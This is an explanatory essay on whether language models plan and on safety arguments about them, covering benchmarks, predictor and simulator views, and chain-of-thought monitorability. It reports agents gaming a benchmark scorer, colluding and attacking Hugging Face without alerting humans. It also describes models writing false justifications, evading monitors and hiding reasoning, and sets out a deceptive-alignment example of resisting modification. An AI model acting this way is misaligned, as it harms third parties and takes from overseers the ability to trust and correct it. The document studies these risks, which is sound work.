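Xu and colleagues' figure of seven is a lower bound for GPT-5.4, because outsiders can't fine-tune it, and more training data might raise the figures for the other models. Star graphs also offer no hints along the way, whereas programming problems and proofs usually do. Still, Newport was wrong if he meant that a model can't plan at all in one pass, and close to right if he meant that it can't plan far. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how long a computation Google's Gemma 3 models can do without writing anything down. These bounds don't measure how much of that depth a model has learned to use, which seems to be very little on star graphs.

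### Planning in writing

A model that writes "5 comes from 8, and 8 comes from 1" no longer needs to hold the search in its activations, so each forward pass has to find only one connection. That is why Xu and colleagues' models could learn to solve problems of depth 20 within 20 training updates once they had examples of the written search to imitate.

Harder tests come from automated planning, a field that has held competitions between specialised programs for decades. These programs read problems in a formal language called PDDL. One file lists the possible actions, along with each action's conditions and effects, and another gives the starting situation and the goal. In a delivery problem, a truck can drive only between connected cities, and a valid plan might be to load a package in Paris, drive to London and unload it. Another program can check every step of a plan, so people don't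 have to judge whether it works.

Early language models did very badly on such problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that newer models no longer do. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an older benchmark. The language models had no tools and had to write out the complete plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

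The researchers also replaced every name, such as "drive", "truck" and "Paris", with a random string to test whether models relied on familiar words. This makes no difference to classical planners, which ignore what names mean.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
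| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The results in this table contradict Newport's prediction. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, in a domain about controlling lifts. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 to training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, though the two models also differ in other ways.

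Gemini's lead over the best classical planner depends on one domain, however. In Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu leads by 211 to 201. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain with repetitive actions but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. "Rival" is a fair word for Gemini's overall result, but its performance relative to Scorpion Maidu varies widely between kinds of problem.

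Disguised names don't fully rule out memory. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the underlying puzzle, such as Sokoban, from its structure. It did this in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. If recognition explained its success, disguising the names should have hurt more in the domains where it didn't recognise the puzzle, but it solved seven fewer problems in each group. Studying a different method, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* that language models sometimes planned better with meaningless names, which is hard to explain if they mainly retrieve solutions through familiar words.

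A model can solve these problems without comparing possible futures. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom. This always works, but it produces longer plans than necessary because it also takes apart stacks that were already right. Any valid plan counted in this test. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

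Models do work out some consequences in their written reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a Gemini model that had to move a block from the bottom of a tower. The model traced which blocks stood on top, listed the seven in the way, and then planned to remove them. The text came from a public interface that shows only a summary of the reasoning, so we can't tell how many alternatives the model considered and dropped.

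A model also doesn't seem to have the whole solution in its activations before it starts writing. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on activations during written reasoning, across 12 datasets, to predict coming tokens, the final answer and the length of the reasoning. It found no global plan. A probe's failure is weak evidence by itself, but this result is consistent with the short horizons on star graphs. The model appears to work out much of the plan as it writes.

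Language models need far more computation than classical planners, which typically finish within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. When the names in the problems were disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. Given equal computing resources, the classical planners would easily outperform the language models, at least on problems that someone has already written in PDDL. Unlike these planners, a language model can start from ordinary language and an incomplete description.

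Models also differ widely in how many tokens they use to reach the same result. In the maze tests of *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting used 1,096 tokens for each maze it solved, while Claude Opus 4.7 used 13,000 to 17,000. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered that a path existed in 25 of 28 mazes that had none. Showing that no path exists requires checking every route, so a quick impression helps little.

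### Adding a checker, a search or a world model

The simplest helper for a language model is a checker. The model proposes a plan, and a program simulates it and rejects it if any step is illegal or the goal isn't reached. The model then tries again, perhaps with a note of what went wrong. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one valid plan in $n$ attempts is

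$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a program which checks and backtracks could make up for a model's errors in carrying out a plan, but not for a failure to learn to plan. This claim is too strong for their own small graphs, where a model that picks one of two arms at random needs only two attempts on average to produce a path the checker accepts. The search then comes from the repeated attempts, and the model only supplies legal moves. On a graph with ten two-way choices in a row, blind guessing would need about a thousand attempts. Look-ahead in the model is valuable because it reduces this number.

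A search program can also step in before the plan is complete. In Tree of Thoughts, the language model proposes several next steps, and the program chooses which partial plan to extend. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) sets this out in the terms of classical planning and works through a Blocksworld example:

1. The starting node contains only the description of the problem.
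2. The language model proposes single actions, restricted to legal ways of picking up and placing blocks.
3. Each partial plan gets a cost so far, $g$, which is the number of actions in it.
4. It also gets an estimate $h$ of how much remains to be done.
5. A simulator, not the language model, decides whether the goal has been reached.

A common rule is to extend the partial plan with the lowest $g+h$, where $g$ is the number of actions already in the plan and $h$ is the estimated number still needed. The program would extend a plan with two actions and an estimated three to go before a plan with one action and an estimated six to go. If the estimates are poor, the program spends its time on the wrong plans, so the search still depends on how well the model estimates the remaining actions.

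Search uses many more model calls than a single answer, so a fair comparison has to allow for the difference. Suppose a search runs for five steps, proposes three actions for each partial plan, and keeps the best five plans after each step. It generates 57 partial plans and scores each one, which takes 114 calls if every proposal and every score needs its own call. Writing one complete plan takes five calls, so 114 calls would allow about 22 separate attempts. On arithmetic puzzles like Countdown, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* cites a success rate of 4 per cent for GPT-4 by default. With a checker to identify correct answers, 22 attempts at that rate would succeed 59 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, but a search that scored 59 per cent with 114 calls would not yet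 have shown that it adds anything beyond repetition.

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by having a language model write a Python program for a whole domain, such as a general procedure for Blocksworld, and then running the program on each problem. The method guarantees that the plans obey the rules of the domain. Within the same limits on time and memory, these programs solved more competition problems than classical planners did, including problems with several hundred relevant objects. This is the best result for language models when the amount of computation is roughly equal. The model supplies enough knowledge of the domain to specify how a program should act, but it doesn't look ahead in any particular problem.

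LeCun favours a different design, which he proposed in 2022. The system uses a world model to choose next actions that serve a more distant goal, much as MuZero does in games. Like the robot planner discussed earlier, such a system has far fewer candidates to score when another network proposes sensible actions.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* used taxi routes through Manhattan to test whether text-like training gives a transformer a usable world model. An ordinary transformer always chose a legal next turn on familiar routes, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its behaviour contained connections that don't exist. When they replaced 75 per cent of turns with random detours on routes between new pairs of places, the ordinary transformer still produced a valid route 85 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a model that also predicted its own next activations.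 Multi-token training also reached 95 per cent, so the benefit isn't specific to predicting activations. The experiment shows that a model can have perfect next-step accuracy and still have a faulty map, and that the faults matter when something unexpected happens.

### From a description to a prediction about ability

If a model completes patterns without looking ahead, we would expect it to start with steps that look reasonable and go wrong at the end. In Countdown, for example, a model might be asked to make 24 from the numbers 90, 8, 20 and 50. A correct solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 ÷ 30 = 24. A model that starts with 90 − 50 = 40 and 40 − 20 = 20 has only 20 and 8 left, which can't make 24, so it may write something false such as 20 + 8 = 24. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* found that most calculation errors occurred in the last equation. GPT-4's reversed poem went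 wrong in the same way.

A model that looks ahead, but not far enough, should make different mistakes from one that picks an arm at random, which would often land on the wrong arm. When Xu and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on longer arms than it could handle, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were points on the correct arm. It had worked back from the goal and stopped before reaching the first step.

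You can't tell from the word "planning" how far a model can look ahead, on which problems, or how many tokens it needs. Nobody could have deduced from it that GPT-4o would learn depth five but fail at depth six, or that Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve every problem in one domain and about a third in another. A high score doesn't show that a model is planning either, because a model can solve Blocksworld by following a fixed procedure. Finding out what a model can plan requires testing it on the relevant kind of problem, with written reasoning off and then on, and counting the tokens. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) makes this comparison with the same system instructions in both conditions, and argues that "planning" covers two distinct abilities.

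## Judging safety arguments that treat the model as a predictor

When Gemini 3.1 Pro works out how to rearrange a tower of blocks, the goal comes from the prompt. Some researchers find this reassuring. If a language model only predicts text, they reason, it has no aims of its own that could conflict with ours. The argument has four steps:

1. Training on prediction produces a predictor, which gives an output because it is a likely continuation and not because of what it will bring about.
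2. A predictor has no goal in the world, so it doesn't act to change the world.
3. Its dangers therefore come from what people ask it to predict and what they do with the answers.
4. Developers can make it safe by controlling its prompts and the text it learns from.

### Simulators and careful conditioning

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 as simulators. On this view, a language model is like the laws of physics for a small world. The text so far is the state of that world, and the model's predictions determine how it can develop. Any goals belong to the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, rather than to the model. This explains why the same model can write as a careful doctor in one conversation and as a swindler in the next, which is harder to explain if the model has a single goal.

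Janus argued that a model trained only to predict can simulate characters with any goals and any degree of skill, so the simulator view doesn't guarantee that models are safe. The view is also about how text develops when a program samples from the model, and it doesn't imply that the network predicts the next word by working through events in the world one after another.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed a similar view into a plan for using powerful models safely. They compare a model's training text to the output of a camera. The world produces web pages, and software collects and filters them, so a good predictor needs some model of the world behind the pages. A prompt serves as an observation. The model infers what kind of world would produce that text and predicts what else the camera would show. To obtain a year of research, someone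 could give the model a record of a researcher starting a project and have it predict a record from a year later.

The difficulty is that a prompt supplies observations and not facts. The words "New York Times" above an article make it likelier that the newspaper published it, but a forger could have written them. A request for an unusually good answer is also evidence about who wrote the answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems write 5 per cent of the papers on some problem, and that one in 50 of their papers contains a breakthrough, compared with one in 1,000 papers by people. If the prompt implies that a paper contains a breakthrough, then

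$$P(\text{AI author}\mid\text{breakthrough})=\frac{0.05\times0.02}{0.05\times0.02+0.95\times0.001}\approx0.51.$$

The model would now be predicting an AI author about half the time, and that AI might be malign. Hubinger and colleagues regarded this as potentially fatal. Their main remedy was to choose prompts that make a trustworthy human author more likely, which they considered the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

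Their plan depends on training producing a predictor, which they don't take for granted. They list other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent that seeks power, and say that nobody can safely use a model knowing only that it was trained to predict. They expect training to produce a predictor more easily than a system with most other aims, because prediction is a simple objective. This is a reason for hope, but it doesn't show that any particular model is a predictor.

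The predictor also has to be myopic, meaning that each output is the best available prediction and never a way of making later predictions easier. A myopic predictor can still plan backward in couplets, because representing "rabbit" early helps it predict "starving".

Suppose people continue some text with one word 60 per cent of the time and another word 40 per cent, and the second word makes the rest of the text much easier to predict. A myopic predictor gives the second word a probability of 40 per cent. A network that gave it 70 per cent would not be myopic, because it would be sacrificing accuracy on this word for accuracy on later ones. The experiments on rhymes and articles didn't test for this.

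### Building a predictor that stays one

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, which starts from the view that ordinary training doesn't produce a safe predictor. The paper traces the danger to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. The proposal is to build a system for which the first step of the argument holds.

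Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues first proposed this system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would generate theories to explain observed data and use them to calculate the probabilities of answers to questions. It is meant to model the world, not just human language, and to have no persistent goals and no awareness of its own situation.

The 2026 version requires developers to store most text as a record that somebody made a claim. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so, and the system has to estimate from all the evidence whether the claim is true. In the same way, the system treats a person's stated wish to survive as something to explain rather than a pattern to continue.

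Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing that happens after a prediction is released can influence how developers train or select the system. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards preferred states of the world. If a task requires action, separate code that people can inspect proposes the action, and the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. Answers are checked the same way, and the system withholds any answer that would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving none.

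Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster despite the check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the networks that training could start from do this, and nothing in training directly favours those that do. Suppose a disaster requires 20 underestimates, each with a probability of one in ten. The probability of all 20 is $10^{-20}$ if they are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all have the same cause. So the argument depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't introduce a shared cause.

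The proof also measures harm against what the available evidence supports, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the risks of agents that developers build around the predictor. The paper lists requirements for turning text into records of claims but gives no finished method. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that the system might acquire agentic properties by accident or because someone deliberately modifies it.

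Cost is another obstacle, since *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that designs of this kind depart considerably from the standard way of training leading models, and that the long-term plan for Scientist AI involves training from scratch. Scientist AI could still be useful sooner as a check on agents, however developers built them. *AI Safety* recommends combining such a check with other, partly independent controls. The proposal is the best argument that a predictor could be safe, but it doesn't support the claim that current chat models are safe, because their training breaks the proposal's rules.

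### When the predicted text is an action

A system with no goals of its own can still output the next action of an agent it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would.

Suppose someone asks Scientist AI how likely a certain hacker is to attack a server, and it outputs 30 per cent. A language model might have learned the same probability. If a prompt leads it to write as that hacker, and a program carries out the commands sampled from it, it will attack the server in about 30 per cent of runs.

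So the second step fails for the system as a whole, even if the network has no goal. The simulated hacker could also be competent, since language models can write valid plans of more than a thousand steps. Defenders of the simulator view can reply that the goal belongs to the character. The harm to the server's owner is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. A different prompt might remove a goal that came from the prompt, whereas a goal that training has built into the network would appear under many prompts.

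### A forecast that makes itself true

A predictor can also change the world without simulating anyone. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster's published estimates. If the forecaster puts a bank's chance of failing below 50 per cent, few people withdraw their money and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the estimate is 50 per cent or more, people rush to withdraw and the chance of failure is 99 per cent.

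| Published forecast | Chance of failure that results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.1100 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Two of these forecasts are correct once people have reacted to them. The forecast of 99 per cent also has the smallest error, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than a bank that usually survives. If developers scored forecasts after publication and kept the most accurate forecaster, they would favour the one that ruins the bank, even if it didn't represent the bank's failure as a goal.

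Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid this pressure. Training on a fixed record of past banks does so because the forecasts can't affect banks that have already failed or survived. It doesn't determine which of the two correct forecasts the system will give, so the check for harm still matters. If the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing without a forecast, a forecast of 99 per cent raises the log odds of failure by about 7.5, so the check would block it at any lower threshold. But the check works only if the system correctly predicts how depositors will react. The example therefore weakens the argument that a system has no effect because it has no goal, but it supports keeping the effects of forecasts out of training.

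### Feedback from outputs to training

In 2023 Jan Kulveit argued in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that pure predictors tend not to stay that way, because their outputs enter the world that later models learn from. If a model comes up with a very good explanation of a formula, many users may learn it, and it may spread into papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on that text, any computation that produces the explanation predicts the text well. Training therefore strengthens that computation, partly because its earlier output changed the world to match its predictions. Kulveit stresses that this can happen without the model wanting anything.

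Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways to close this loop, from loosest to tightest. A model's published text can end up in the training data of its successor, developers can fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or they can update it continuously from its outputs and the responses to them. They expected commercial incentives to push developers towards tighter loops.

The argument is plausible, but Kulveit calls the predicted consequences speculative. One model's text is mixed with text from many people and other models, and an effect that takes a year to return gives training only a weak signal. The feedback loop also requires successive models to be similar enough for the same computation to recur. The argument casts doubt on the claim that training on prediction produces only a predictor, but only where this feedback is strong.

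Reinforcement learning creates a much faster loop, within training itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning is still a form of conditioning. This applies when developers penalise the model for departing from its pretrained predictions. If $p(x)$ is the pretrained probability of an answer, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

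$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives a frank answer 90 per cent of the time and a flattering one 10 per cent of the time, and raters score the flattering one a point higher. With $\beta=1$, the best policy flatters 23 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it flatters more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The same formula describes both cases, but in the second the reward almost entirely determines the answer. Calling the second model a predictor of human text is misleading. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether their framework was the best way to understand models trained on human ratings.

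### Testing whether text about misaligned AI produces it

The predictor view leads to a recommendation that researchers can test. If a chatbot predicts how an AI assistant would behave, then the text about AI in its training data should affect its behavior. The internet contains many stories and technical papers about misaligned AI systems, which pursue outcomes that their developers and users don't intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that this text may act as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and suggests filtering it out of training data, although this might reduce a model's other abilities.

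Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with documents about AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

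The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to choose whether its successor would be loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the scenarios based on articles, but not for those based on textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
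|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and the effect carried over to scenarios without matching documents. The evidence that text about misaligned AI causes misalignment is much weaker. Adding such text raised the misalignment rate by six points on the article scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. Removing text helped, but the filter removed AI discussion in general as well as negative portrayals, so we can't tell which removal was responsible.

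Later training reduced the differences. After the researchers trained all the models as assistants and prompted them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the one trained on good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on text about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. The assistant training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers use for reasoning.

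Tice and colleagues also found that developers don't need to start early. Adding good examples in only the last 1 per cent of pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 15 per cent in the finished assistant, compared with 13 per cent when they were present throughout. Average performance on other tests dropped by two to four points. These results come from small models making single choices, with one training run per condition. They don't show what a capable agent would do over thousands of steps.

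Experiments on larger models add synthetic documents after pretraining, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) treats as an approximation of adding them during pretraining. In *Propensities Please* (2026), training the model Kimi K2.6 on documents about particular cues made it falsify or misrepresent data more often, by up to 45 percentage points, but only when the matching cue was present.

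Training a model on documents can also fail to change what it learns from rewards. Models that learn to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, sometimes become misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

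Training text therefore influences how a model behaves as an AI, as the predictor view implies. The evidence is stronger for adding examples of good behaviour than for deleting discussions of danger, but developers have little reason to expect either change to cancel the effects of later reinforcement learning.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a language model with tools, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what some of the agents did.

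The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and had started looking for ways to cheat.

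METR infers that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it, not to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, AI classifiers labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as interested in helping peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they say that the first two motives were often hard to separate.

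The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that could only help others. A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents occasionally stopped a particular action on ethical grounds, as when one vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

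The agents also wrongly concluded, from a paper on the benchmark, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained in unintended ways. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed. They spent days preparing for the evaluation they expected, which is planning at the level of the whole system.

The transcripts don't show that the network contains a lasting goal of getting high scores, because they fit two accounts. Someone who favours the simulator view could say that the model was predicting what a persistent hacker would write next, and that a message board full of collaborators made joining in the most likely continuation. Someone who sees the model as an agent could say that reinforcement learning had rewarded high scores however the model got them. A researcher also mentioned that training had taught agents to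 collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of the behaviour on either account.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details about how it trained and used the internal model. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

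The claim that a pure predictor would be harmless doesn't cover these agents, because they had tools and their training had gone beyond prediction. The incident therefore doesn't refute the claim, but the claim is also no reason to think the agents are safe. Their actions were dangerous whether they were completing patterns or planning ahead, so decisions about access and supervision don't have to wait for an explanation.

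To learn more, researchers could tell the agents that the scorer ignores transcripts and see whether they stop trying to fool it. They could also fill the message board with agents that refuse to take part, while leaving the benefits of cheating unchanged. If most agents then refused too, that would suggest they had been following what others did more than pursuing a score. Running versions of the model from before and after each stage of reinforcement learning would show when the behaviour appeared. The investigators couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and cut off its own researchers' access.

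## Judging whether plans can be hidden from oversight

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out much of their reasoning before they acted. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, regards that text as one of the only ways investigators could piece together what happened. Future investigators may not have such a record. Contrary to the claim that a predictor has no goals, training might give a network a goal that nobody chose, and the network might pursue it without writing it down.

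### Search that nobody programmed

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective it uses a mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

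We can't identify an optimiser by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only the person who designed the cap searched for a way to do that.

Developers choose the score used in training, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is the goal the network learns to pursue. In one of the paper's examples, a network is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same score in these mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second network would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

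By this definition, much of the planning that researchers have found in language models is not optimisation. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming has a target, but we have no evidence that it compared candidates. The Sokoban network comes closer, since it extends routes, abandons blocked ones and tries others. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, though they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. So even if we clearly showed that a network searches, we would not know what it searches for outside the task at hand.

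### Planning, lasting goals and concealment

The most troubling case in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment, in which a network scores well in training only to protect a different objective. For example, a robot moves around a small grid for five rounds. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. They can modify it only after the first and second rounds. If the robot goes to B in round one, they change its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times.

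Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behaviour:

1. The network's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. A robot that cared only about the current round would go straight to B.
2. The network must have some model of what training selects for. Otherwise it has no reason to hold back.
3. It must expect the threat of modification to end. If the developers could modify the robot after every round, waiting would never earn it more than one visit to B.

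The experiments on rhymes, articles and chess moves show that a representation of a later step can shape an earlier one, which is planning, but they don't test any of these conditions. To test for a lasting goal, researchers would have to check whether a model works towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks and finds a new route when they block the old one. To test for concealment, they would have to change only the model's reasons to think someone is watching and check whether its behaviour changes. Leela looks ahead in chess positions, but it has nobody to deceive and shows no sign of a goal that lasts beyond the game.

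A model can cause harm without a plan. Suppose training has often rewarded a coding model for making error messages disappear. It may learn to delete a failing test as automatically as it closes a bracket, without representing the consequences. A search for hidden plans would find nothing, but the user would still have broken software. A model can also leave something out when it explains its actions without intending to hide it, perhaps because explanations in its training text seldom mention such things.

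### How much of a plan has to be written down

Hanna and Ameisen say latent planning is worth studying partly because a model that plans without writing could scheme without alerting anyone who reads its output. An unwritten chain of steps can't be longer than the number of layers, so to work out a longer plan, the model has to write intermediate results into the text, where someone can read them.

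In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought an opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. They recommend that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

The argument has good support for elaborate plans. GPT-5.4 without written reasoning managed only about seven steps on star graphs, and the Qwen-3 models did little to prepare for a rhyme a few words away. But a harmful act can take as little as one decision, such as changing a number in a report. The robot's strategy ("go to A until training ends") is also short once learned, and a network wouldn't have to work it out again each time. A model that breaks into a server may not have to write down why it is looking for a weakness, though it probably has to write down how it finds one.

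Developers can also raise the limit with a design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in which the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Suppose a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 of them four times. The longest chain between two tokens grows from 60 layers to 120, and none of the extra steps appear as text. The design is attractive because it can save computation. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less.

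OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. In reply to critics, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the method's use so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Extra depth doesn't automatically produce longer plans, because models seem to have trouble learning to use the depth they already have, but it does remove the guarantee that limited depth keeps those plans short.

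Architecture is only one influence on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can identify what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two proxies for it, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes when it reasons. Models that predict text better after pretraining reason better without writing, as do models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

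Control over the text is not evidence of deceit. According to Inc. Russia's report on the same study, models with more control were not always better at evading monitors. The report also describes OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so a company willing to pay for that computation could gain some visibility into its model's reasoning.

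### Whether the text is a faithful record

Overseers also need the model to write its plan down accurately. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models test questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

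These percentages may exaggerate how uninformative the text is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also cites many studies in which researchers could predict the final answer from the early steps of the written reasoning. The later steps might then be justifying an answer that was already settled, or the questions might have been easy.

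In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to control their written reasoning when asked. By September this had begun to change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better, is less likely to put incriminating information in it, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to.

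These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. A model that is harder to check can still behave better, but its better behavior is harder to confirm. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument from limited depth would lead to the same conclusion. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

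The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, from its own testing, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

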